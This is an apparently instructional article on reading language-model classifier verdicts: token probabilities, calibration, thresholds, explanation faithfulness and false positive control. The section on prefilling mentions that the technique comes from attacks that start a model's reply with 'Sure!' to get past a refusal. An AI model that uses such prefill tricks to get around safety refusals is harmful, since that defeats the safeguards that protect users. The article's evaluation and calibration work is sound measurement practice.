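# Reading a Language Model Classifier's Verdict: Token Probabilities and Generated Explanations

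## What a language model classifier outputs and what counts as its decision

A language model classifier is a text-generating model used to sort inputs into classes. It takes a prompt and generates its answer as a word, instead of having one output per class like a conventional classifier. Companies use such classifiers to screen comments, filter messages to and from chatbots, and check whether a generated answer agrees with its source documents.

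A forum forbids personal attacks, and a user writes "Only an idiot would park there." The forum's software gives a language model the rule and the comment and asks whether the comment breaks the rule, with "yes" or "no" as the allowed answers. The model answers "yes". It assigns probabilities to the possible answers before it produces one, and it may write a paragraph of explanation afterward. The probabilities show which answer the model favors and how strongly. The explanation gives reasons for the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

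### From logits to a verdict score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "yes" is usually one token, while rarer words take several. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 5 and "no" a logit of 4 at the position where the answer is due, and all other tokens together contribute 9 to the sum. Then *e*⁵ is about 148, *e*⁴ about 55 and the sum about 212, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.26 and everything else 0.04.

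Something still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "yes", every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the same comment would get a "yes" in about 70 runs out of 100 and a "no" in about 26. (A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, values below 1 sharpen it.)

The verdict tokens are the tokens that state the class, here "yes" and "no". The verdict score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both verdict tokens, which is 0.70 / 0.96, or about 0.73. With only two verdict tokens, the score depends only on the gap between their logits and equals 1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap)). A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

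### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a decision when someone compares it with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the forum removes the parking comment, and at 0.9 the comment stays up.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that it catches. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, on 665 Taiwanese prompts. It flagged 14 of the 532 safe prompts, an FPR of 2.6%, and caught 75 of the 133 unsafe ones, a recall of 56%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, was 75 out of 89, or 84%. Precision depends on how common harmful inputs are. A fifth of these prompts were unsafe, compared with only about 7% in the larger pool the data came from. At that lower rate, the same FPR and recall would give a precision of a little over 60%.

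Raising a threshold can lower recall and the FPR but cannot raise either, so a classifier's recall means little without the FPR at the same threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

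Calibration concerns the values of the scores rather than their order. If a classifier gives 100 comments a score of about 0.8 and about 80 of them break the rule, it is well calibrated at that score. If only 60 do, it is overconfident by 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over the whole range of scores.

A classifier can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judges user accounts at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content platform. Extra training on the platform's policies raised the model's recall on risky accounts from 56.2% to 71.3%, at a threshold that kept precision at 95%, but also raised its calibration error from 0.128 to 0.176. Rescaling the scores afterwards cut that error about sixfold and didn't change recall, because it preserved the order of the scores. An operator who only needs a cutoff can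 therefore tolerate poor calibration, but reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that an account is risky requires good calibration.

### Where yes/no scoring came from

The method grew out of research on whether models can judge their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and took the probability of the first option as P(True), the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The largest model was well calibrated on such questions except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without examples in the prompt, most of those scores were near 50% and calibration was poor.

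Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety screening in *Llama Guard*. At Meta, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe content, the violated categories on the next. Both words are single tokens in that model's vocabulary, so the probability of the first token can serve as the classifier's score. Their main metric is calculated across all thresholds, and they could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service because neither supplied a probability. Almost three years later, Wu and colleagues left Claude, Doubao and GLM out of their comparison because the interfaces to those models returned no token probabilities.

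### Four meanings of "the model's decision"

People use the phrase to mean at least four things. The simplest is the emitted verdict, the label the model writes. For the parking comment, that label is "yes".

Some mean the distribution that label came from, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and the remainder. A death threat with a "yes" probability of 0.99 gets the same label as the parking comment, and only the distribution distinguishes the two results.

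The system verdict is the decision that the deployed software acts on. The forum with a threshold of 0.9 leaves the parking comment up although the model wrote "yes". Real systems also separate the model's label from the action on purpose. At Xiaohongshu, an older model flags accounts first, and SIRF then labels them Black (risky), White (benign) or Gray (borderline). The platform automatically escalates a Black account only if its score clears an extreme percentile of the Black scores. It releases the confident White accounts and leaves all others, including the remaining Black ones, to the older procedure. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a safety classifier from Alibaba's AAIG team, has a similar separation and lets operators change what counts as a violation at run time without retraining it.

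Finally, "decision" can mean an answer already encoded in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and logits. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, can sometimes recover the answer before the model writes anything. For example, *PGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter that classifies a user's request before a chatbot begins its reply, by reading the chatbot's hidden states while the chatbot processes the request.

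I would not grant this last sense the word "decision" too quickly.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it when it writes the verdict. This matters most when a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict, comes between the probed activations and the verdict.

### When the score and the emitted verdict must agree

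With a one-token answer and greedy decoding, the token probabilities determine the verdict, because greedy decoding always emits the most probable token in the vocabulary. If the model emits "yes", then "yes" had a higher probability than "no", and the verdict score is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues use the same identity, since their score is the probability of the first token the model emits, which under greedy decoding is the maximum at that position. Agreement between score and verdict in 1,000 cases out of 1,000 is a useful check that the code reads the right position and the right tokens, but it isn't a finding about the model. The disagreement that sampling produces isn't one either, because the probabilities already determine how often "no" will appear.

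The answer from greedy decoding is no longer guaranteed to match the score once the probabilities of several tokens are pooled. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are different tokens, and a careful scoring method adds their probabilities together, as *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does for the spellings of colour words. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.32 and "Yes" 0.24. Greedy decoding outputs "No", but the pooled score for yes is 0.56 / 0.96, or about 0.58.

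First-token probabilities are also unreliable when the model writes other text before its verdict. A chat model may open with "The comment criticises…" and reach its answer two sentences later. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first position are then for an answer that the model never gave. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the scores were a very poor guide to the written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust to changes in the question, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text. Both papers tested general instruction-tuned models. First-token probabilities are much safer to use with a classifier trained, like Llama Guard, to put the label first. That training matters a great deal, since the base model produced only malformed outputs when Inan and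 colleagues asked it for the same labels.

Reading the label probabilities after the model has finished reasoning fixes part of this problem. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) append the opening of an answer field to the model's finished reasoning and read the probabilities at that point. The score depends on that particular reasoning, so another sampled chain could produce a different score.

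Changing the threshold can also make score-based decisions differ from the verdicts the model emits. Chegini and colleagues call a cutoff of 0.5 on the normalised score "greedy classification", because it reproduces the model's default choice between the two labels. With a cutoff of 0.9, the model still answers "yes" for every input that scores between 0.5 and 0.9, but the system lets those inputs through. One has to measure how many inputs fall in that range.

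### Agreement, correctness and cause

Whether the score matches the verdict, whether the verdict is correct, and whether an explanation gives the verdict's cause are three separate questions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, report a case that shows the difference. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% on "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle it, and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model put 93.8% on "entailment", meaning that it does follow, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

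The second score matches the second verdict, which is correct according to the dataset. The explanation still omits the word that changed the verdict. Sweeping may well have played some part, but the man was sweeping in the first version too, so it doesn't explain the change by itself.

A score of 0.99 can match its label perfectly even when the label is wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed a prompt to several safety classifiers a little at a time. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, its position determined the outcome, and the classifiers became extremely confident at harmful-looking patterns even when these were spurious. This is an illustration in a paper that advocates a rival method, so it gives no error rate.

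### Explanations before and after the verdict

A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own verdict. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, distinguish several forms. For the parking comment, the model might write out reasoning steps, name "idiot" as the decisive word, or state that it would have answered "no" if the comment had said "newcomer" instead. The last form is the easiest to check because one can make the change and run the model again.

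Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. A moderator can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but she can't judge faithfulness that way, because nobody has a list of the true causes to compare it with. "The comment calls other drivers idiots" is a plausible reason for a "yes", but it would be unfaithful if the word "park" had caused the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the demand for convincing, user-friendly explanations may make explanations less faithful. Their argument is about incentives and training, and their paper does not measure this effect.

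A language model generates text from left to right, so a chain of thought written before the verdict can influence it, but a post-verdict explanation, written afterward, cannot. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, where the prediction depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes how the model reached its prediction. A post-verdict explanation can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

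Many safety classifiers put the verdict first for speed. *SentGuard* (2026) emits its label before its evidence so that the software can act without waiting for the evidence. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) is instructed to start with "Yes" or "No" and then go through the question step by step "to be sure we answer correctly". Because these steps come after the answer, they cannot correct it or affect the score from the first token.

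*YuFeng-XGuard* likewise takes its decision and confidence from the first token and generates an explanation only on request. Larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote and checked the rationales in its training data. Such training teaches a classifier to produce the justification that another model would give for a label. The developers describe the explanations as exposing the model's underlying reasoning, but this training tends to make them plausible without establishing what determined the first token.

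## Extracting the score and checking it against the model's answer

A verdict score depends on where in the output you read it and which tokens you count. Getting either wrong still produces a number between 0 and 1, so the score still looks valid. The extraction therefore needs its own test before anyone sets a threshold on the score.

### From the prompt to a number

The first step is to fix the answer format with a prompt that names the permitted labels and asks for nothing else. For open models, *System1-Arena* (2026) uses a system message that tells the model it is a classifier and asks for only the label. Each prompt contains one question, and every yes/no question ends with "Reply yes or no."

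The second step is to bring the model to the verdict position. A chat model receives the conversation in a template whose markers show where each turn begins. If the prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, the next token is the first token of the reply. One can also prefill the reply by writing its opening words, such as "Verdict:", and letting the model continue, which makes a preamble less likely. If a model reasons first, the verdict position comes after the reasoning. For example, *System1-Arena* reads the labels of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, after its reasoning message.

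Third, one collects the spellings of each label, with and without capitals and a leading space. Ignoring spaces and capitals and then requiring an exact match is safer than accepting every token that begins with the right letters, since "not" also begins with "no". The probability of a two-token label is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses this calculation for two-digit numbers. It counts "2" as an answer only if the output ends there, because "2" could also be the start of "20". Verdict labels have the same problem, since "un" could be the start of "unsafe" or "unclear".

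Fourth, one adds up the spellings and normalises:

p = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

The same quantity in log-odds form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln P(yes tokens) − ln P(no tokens)

With one spelling per label, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. With several spellings, one has to add the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because adding logits would multiply the probabilities. Log-odds are also better to store, because scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same but have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2.

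The fifth step is to record the probability that falls on all other tokens, because normalising hides it. Thelwall and Yang (2025) give an example in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate research articles from 1\* to 4\* and printed the probabilities behind one reply, "Score: 3\*". At the first position, "Score" had a probability of 0.77, and the only rating among the five tokens listed was "3", at 0.0006. Normalising over the ratings listed there would give "3" a probability of 100%. At the fourth position, where the rating appears, "3" had 0.9968, "2" had 0.0032 and "4" had 0.00005.

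Thelwall and Yang find the right position by scanning the reply for the first token that is a valid rating. They also cap the reply at five tokens, so that the first rating is the verdict and not part of a discussion of possible ratings.

There is no principled threshold for how much leftover probability is too much. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens, flags any case where they total less than 0.90, and excludes those cases from analyses that need the full distribution. That is a reasonable starting point for research, but a forum can't leave a comment out, so it would have to send such cases to a moderator or parse the written answer instead.

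### A worked example

Suppose the probabilities at the verdict position are 0.34 for "Yes", 0.14 for "yes", 0.41 for "No", 0.03 for "no" and 0.08 for everything else. The yes tokens add up to 0.48 and the no tokens to 0.44, so the score is 0.48 / 0.92, or 0.52, and the log-odds are 0.09. Greedy decoding still outputs "No", because 0.41 is the largest single probability. Sampling would produce a spelling of yes in about 48 runs out of 100 and a spelling of no in about 44.

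Two common shortcuts give different numbers. Counting only the capitalised spellings gives 0.34 / 0.75, or 0.45. Chu and colleagues use the other shortcut for their Taiwanese safety classifier. They take the probability of the first token the model emits and, if that token is "safe", subtract it from 1 to get the score for "unsafe". Here that gives a yes score of 1 − 0.41, or 0.59, because it counts everything except "No" as yes, including "no" and the unrelated tokens. If a classifier is trained to begin with one of two fixed words, the probability left for other tokens should be close to zero, so the rule does little harm. With a general chat model, that leftover probability can be large enough to put the score on the opposite side of 0.5 from the emitted verdict.

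### An audit of the score

These choices matter a great deal in an example built to be close. Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured their effect in practice in *Auditing the Judge*. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then judged their own solutions with YES or NO. Gulati and Wunder used the pooled score as the baseline for a probe and checked in an appendix that this baseline wasn't unfairly weak.

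Prefix matching on "no" accepts 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " not" and " November". Switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011 in any of the six combinations of model and benchmark, presumably because the extra tokens had almost no probability at the verdict position. They would have more under a looser prompt, where a reply could begin "Not according to the rule", so exact matching is still better.

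Commercial interfaces usually return only the most probable tokens. To imitate one, Gulati and Wunder kept only the top 20, which changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. The top 20 contained neither verdict in at most 7 of 4,883 cases for any combination, and those cases received a neutral score of 0.5. If only one verdict is missing, its probability is above zero but no higher than that of the last token listed, which sets a bound on how extreme the true score can be.

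The scores were severely saturated, with between 68% and 96% of them within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and saturation can get worse when a model reasons before its verdict. The scores could still be used to rank items. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, 1,270 of the 1,319 scores were that close to 0 or 1, but the scores took 144 different values, and only two items were tied at a cutoff that sends the lowest 5% for review.

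The last part of the audit shows that this surviving order is valuable. Gulati and Wunder replaced the score with the bare verdict and recomputed the AUROC. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, it fell from 0.873 to 0.582, and the smallest drop in any combination was from 0.848 to 0.703. A bare verdict has only two values, so its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong solutions marked NO and the share of correct ones marked YES. A judge that marked every correct solution YES and 16% of the wrong ones NO would have an AUROC of 0.58. Such a judge marks most wrong solutions YES, but it can give that YES a probability of 0.97 for wrong solutions and 0.9999 for correct ones, and ranking by score uses the difference.

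Three small models judging their own mathematics provide limited evidence for a general rule. In this setting, discarding the probability made a very large difference, while the spelling list and the top-20 cap hardly mattered. This suggests putting effort into preserving the probability before refining the other two.

### When the first token isn't the verdict

In Gulati and Wunder's setup, the verdict tokens were at the top of the distribution. In 2024, *My Answer is C* showed how badly the method fails when they aren't. The study asked six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, each with the options in ten different orders. The first-token choice differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smaller model's first-token choice and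 written answer differed on 51.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text.

Refusals explain part of the mismatch. A model that opens with "I" to decline still assigns some probability to "A" and "B", and the scoring method picks the larger. Sample answers in the prompt also contributed. When the instructions included the sample "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the sample. The written answers were spread more evenly. A moderation prompt whose only worked example ends in "yes" could similarly bias the first-token score toward "yes".

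Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways it arises. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, it is a valid label but isn't being used as one, as in "A possible answer could be C". The same thing happens with a yes/no classifier when the model begins its answer with "No doubt this breaks the rule".

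Their remedy is to prefill the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this raised the share of questions on which the most probable token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%. Accuracy under the conventional score, which uses only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The leftover probability should be recorded as well, because the original 63.1% accuracy did not reveal that the model was about to write something other than a valid label on about nine questions in ten.

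The gains from prefilling are not quite as consistent across models and datasets as Cappelletti and colleagues describe. After prefilling, Microsoft's Phi-4 still opened with a valid label on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. Mistral-Nemo's rate of valid labels fell from 56.5% to 53.9% on a test of social reasoning, and Gemma-7B lost 13 points of accuracy on a test of moral judgement. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than prefilling, though for Gemma-2-9B on MMLU it produced nearly the whole improvement by itself. One therefore has to test these methods with the particular model and prompt.

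Prefilling also raises a problem in principle, because it can change whether the model answers at all. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the model's reply with "Sure!" to get past a refusal. Prefilling "Verdict:" can likewise get a verdict from a model that would otherwise decline to classify a comment full of slurs. A forum may well want that, but the score then describes the prefilled system. If the deployed prompt has no prefill, the score belongs to an answer that no user receives. The scoring run and the deployed run should therefore use the same text, down to the last character.

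### The space before the label

The last character of the prompt affects which token to score. Most prompts for this kind of scoring end in "Answer:", and the label follows after a space. The model has to produce "D" if the prompt includes that space and " D" if it doesn't. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, these are separate tokens, numbers 35 and 423.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Keeping the space with the label raised the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut its expected calibration error from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points. The largest effect was a gain of over 11% for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense continuation. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first on MMLU when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first when it was in the label. But the calibration error of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B stayed at about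 20 percentage points either way.

A likely reason is that a tokenizer processing "Answer: D" as a whole attaches the space to the letter, so the model has rarely seen a bare space before an answer in training. Pooling "yes" with " yes" counts the probability of both spellings, but it can't undo the effect of the unusual context on the distribution. It is therefore better to end the prefill at the colon. Cappelletti and colleagues print their template with a space after the colon and didn't test the alternative. *Mind the Gap* found no significant difference in accuracy when the model reasoned before answering, though calibration still improved.

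### A preference for one label

A model may favour one label whatever the input. *My Answer is C* cites several studies in which models favoured option "A", and its own tests with shuffled questions show that such effects influence first-token scores more than written answers. For each model, it measured the entropy of the choices across the ten orderings, which is 0 if the choice never changes. For the smallest Llama 2 model under the loosest instruction, the entropy was 1.19 for first-token choices and 0.41 for written answers. Written answers were steadier in five of the six models.

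Contextual calibration corrects for this by running the same prompt on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treating any lean in the result as the model's prior preference. For two labels, the correction subtracts the log-odds for the empty input from the log-odds for the real one. Suppose the empty input gets a yes score of 0.30, or log-odds of −0.85. The comment from the worked example had log-odds of 0.09, so its corrected log-odds are 0.93 (calculated from unrounded values) and its corrected score is 0.72.

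The method assumes that an empty input should be split evenly between yes and no, which is doubtful for moderation. "N/A" doesn't break a rule against personal attacks, so a low yes score is correct. Correcting for it would push every comment towards removal.

Swapping the labels avoids this assumption. The model classifies each comment twice, once with "A" meaning "breaks the rule" and once with "B" meaning it, and each run gives the log-odds of A over B. A preference for the letter A adds the same amount to both results, while the evidence about the comment changes sign. If the two runs give 1.5 and 0.3, half their difference, 0.6, is the evidence that the comment breaks the rule, and half their sum, 0.9, is the preference for A. Converting 0.6 to a probability gives a corrected score of 0.65, compared with uncorrected scores of 0.82 from the first run and 0.43 from the second. The method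 needs a second call for every input and assumes that the preference is equally strong in both runs.

An operator who sets a threshold on labelled data may not need either correction. Subtracting a constant from all the log-odds preserves the order of the inputs, as does the rescaling that Wu and colleagues applied, so a threshold refitted afterwards flags the same comments. A constant preference does harm when someone uses 0.5 as the cutoff or treats the score as a probability. If the preference varies from input to input, it also distorts the ranking, and subtracting one constant won't fix that.

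### Repeated runs and repeated samples

Identical requests don't always return identical probabilities. Thelwall and Yang show five queries about the same article. Four of the replies were exactly "Score: 3\*", but the probability of the "3" was 0.82 in two of them and 0.92 in the other two. With a threshold of 0.9, the same article would pass or fail depending on the run. Rounding is one possible cause, since a server that groups requests differently adds numbers in a different order. It is unclear whether rounding alone could produce a gap of ten percentage points, and a provider may also route requests to different hardware.

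Running the model locally doesn't guarantee the same output each time. Gulati and Wunder report that greedy decoding, which should be deterministic, reproduced only about 47% of outputs byte for byte. Much of the output consisted of long solutions, in which one early difference changes everything after it, so a one-word verdict should vary less. But regenerating a solution to score it may produce a different text, and the score would then not apply to the original.

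For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1, with no unlikely tokens excluded, the probability of "yes" must match the share of "yes" answers in the long run. The two can differ if the temperature changes, unlikely tokens are cut off, or the preamble varies between samples. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) remarks that earlier work seldom connects token probabilities with the frequencies of finished answers.

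Thelwall and Yang compared token probabilities with generated ratings, using five runs for each of 96,800 articles. The probabilities from one run predicted the ratings in the other runs closely, though not exactly. Some discrepancy is natural, since each run's probabilities depend on the words that came before the rating in that run.

Sampling repeated answers takes more computation to estimate the same probability. With a true probability of 0.52, a hundred samples give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Sampling hardly works when the probability is near 0 or 1, where most scores lie. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of various people, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.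 In other tasks, the leading answer was more than 14 logits ahead of the next, making it over a million times as likely. A single reading of the token probabilities can distinguish odds like that from 99 to 1, which can't be done from fifty identical answers.

Some people ask the model to state its own percentages instead. These are a poor substitute for the verdict score, though they may be useful for predicting how people would answer. Thelwall and Yang compared stated percentages with the model's own ratings and found them nearly useless. More than half of the replies contained the same four numbers, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. For those articles, the stated figure for 3\* was 40%, but over 90% of the model's actual ratings were 3\*. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described the distribution of human survey answers much better in one reply than it reproduced it by sampling. The two results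 are compatible because Jang and colleagues compared the stated figures with a human population, not with the model's own behaviour.

### Which interfaces return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full distribution. Commercial interfaces vary in how much of it they return, and published accounts of them go out of date quickly. *Certain but not Probable?* (November 2025) reported that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens. A few months earlier, Thelwall and Yang gave OpenAI's maximum as five. *MORABLES* (2025) used the top 20 with GPT-4o and found the answer labels consistently among them, but lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 as not returning log-probabilities.

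OpenAI and DeepSeek thus each have some models that return token probabilities and some that don't, so access depends on the model as well as the company. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) read token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but had to sample GPT-5 repeatedly at temperature 1 and count the answers. Wu and colleagues still found interfaces that didn't return token probabilities in 2026. The newest versions may differ, but the provider's current reference page for the exact model name shows what is available, and one test request with log-probabilities switched on will confirm it.

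Users can still apply a threshold if an interface hides the probabilities but lets them adjust logits. OpenAI's logit_bias parameter adds a chosen constant to the logit of a chosen token. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) test whether the score exceeds a threshold *t* by adding −ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)) to the logit of the positive label and decoding greedily. For a threshold of 0.9, the constant is −2.2. An input with a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.9, which become 0.7 after the adjustment, so the model emits "yes". An input with a score of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.7, which become −0.5, so the model emits "no".

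One call thus shows whether an input's score is above or below the threshold. Repeated calls with different constants would narrow down the score itself, but each input would then need several calls. Plaud and colleagues instead make one call per labelled example, each with a randomly drawn threshold. From these one-bit results they can estimate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). With 1,000 examples, not seeing the exact scores adds a random error of at most about 0.02 to the estimate.

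The method assumes that the model can output only two tokens, one per label. When labels have several spellings, it compares the most probable spelling of each. In the worked example, at a threshold of 0.5, it would therefore return "No" even though the pooled score is 0.52.

### An agreement test

The following test takes an afternoon and catches most extraction errors.

1. Take about 300 inputs from the traffic the classifier will face, including borderline ones. Run the exact deployed prompt with greedy decoding and let the model finish its reply.
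2. Extract the emitted verdict from the whole reply, and check the extraction by hand on a sample. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching found the right answer in only 55% of the survey replies, while a classifier trained for the purpose reached 99%.
3. From the same run, store the pooled score in log-odds, the most probable token at the verdict position and the probability on other tokens. Set aside every input where that leftover exceeds 0.10.
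4. Compare the emitted verdict with the side of 0.5 on which the score falls, and read every disagreement. Split spellings, as in the worked example, explain some of them harmlessly. A preamble, a refusal, a missing spelling or a wrong position does not, and each needs a repair before the test starts again.
5. Send 30 of the inputs five times each and note how far the log-odds move. A threshold can't separate inputs that lie closer together than that.
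6. If the interface allows it, pick 20 inputs with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and sample each 100 times at temperature 1. Among the replies that give a verdict, the share of "yes" should fall within about 0.1 of the score for nearly all of them.

If all 300 verdicts agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1%, so anyone running a system that handles a million comments a day should repeat the comparison on a much larger sample, and again after any change to the model, the tokenizer or the prompt. Gulati and Wunder routinely recomputed every stored score and found an outdated file of probabilities that had passed all their version controls.

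## Setting a threshold and holding the false positive rate

Once the extraction works, someone has to choose a cutoff for the score. The right cutoff is rarely the obvious one, 0.5, where the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes".

### What the errors cost

If a score *p* is calibrated, the best cutoff follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Removing a comment costs (1 − *p*) times the price of a false alarm on average, and leaving it up costs *p* times the price of a miss. Removal is the cheaper option when

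*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The cutoff should be 0.5 only if both errors are equally bad. A forum that considers a missed attack four times as bad as a wrongly removed comment should use a cutoff of 0.2. A platform that bans people based on the verdict, and considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as a miss, should use 0.9.

If the score isn't calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converted seven safety benchmarks into a single task of deciding whether to flag an item, with about equal numbers of harmful and benign items. At the default threshold, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. An operator who replaces one of these models with the other and keeps the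 same threshold will therefore have a very different moderation policy.

### Ranking and calibration

Rescaling can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking, as it did at Xiaohongshu. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same and every cutoff on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant *T*, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. With *T* = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.96. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also correct a bias towards one label. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct a more irregular pattern of errors, but it may create ties by giving neighbouring scores the same value.

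Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the result on the other half. The calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and no label changed, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. Temperature scaling therefore left Llama's false alarms unchanged. Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, which shows a bias towards flagging. Correcting that bias requires adding a constant to the log-odds or changing the threshold. A model with a low calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo had the lowest error of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed more than half of the harmful content.

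Models trained specifically for moderation have similar trouble. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. On prompts written to defeat safety training, the WildGuard model's labels were mostly right, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its probabilities were far off, with a calibration error of 34.9%. Contextual calibration, the correction based on an empty input, worked well for classifying users' prompts, while temperature scaling worked better for classifying chatbots' responses.

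Whether the scores need to be calibrated depends on the decision. If a forum's moderators can read 500 comments a day, they should read the 500 with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. Keeping the FPR below a limit also requires only the order, plus a sample of harmless comments to set the cutoff. Calibration is necessary for the cost formula above and for combining the score with other evidence, such as the user's history.

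Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Half of Hu's items are harmful. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated on such data, and an operator then uses it where 2% of messages are harmful. If the scores within each class are distributed as before, the operator has to add ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.9, to the log-odds. A score of 0.90 then becomes 0.16. The FPR doesn't depend on how common violations are, because it is measured only on harmless inputs.

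### The conformal rule

The usual way to limit the FPR is to find the cutoff that flags 1% of the harmless examples in a validation set and hope that it does the same in use. Conformal calibration is a small correction to this procedure that comes with a proof. For a target FPR of *a*:

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the model, the prompt, any prefill and the list of verdict tokens.
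2. Collect *n* inputs known to be negative, from the traffic the classifier will face. Nobody should have used them to train the model, write the prompt or fit a temperature.
3. Score them and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
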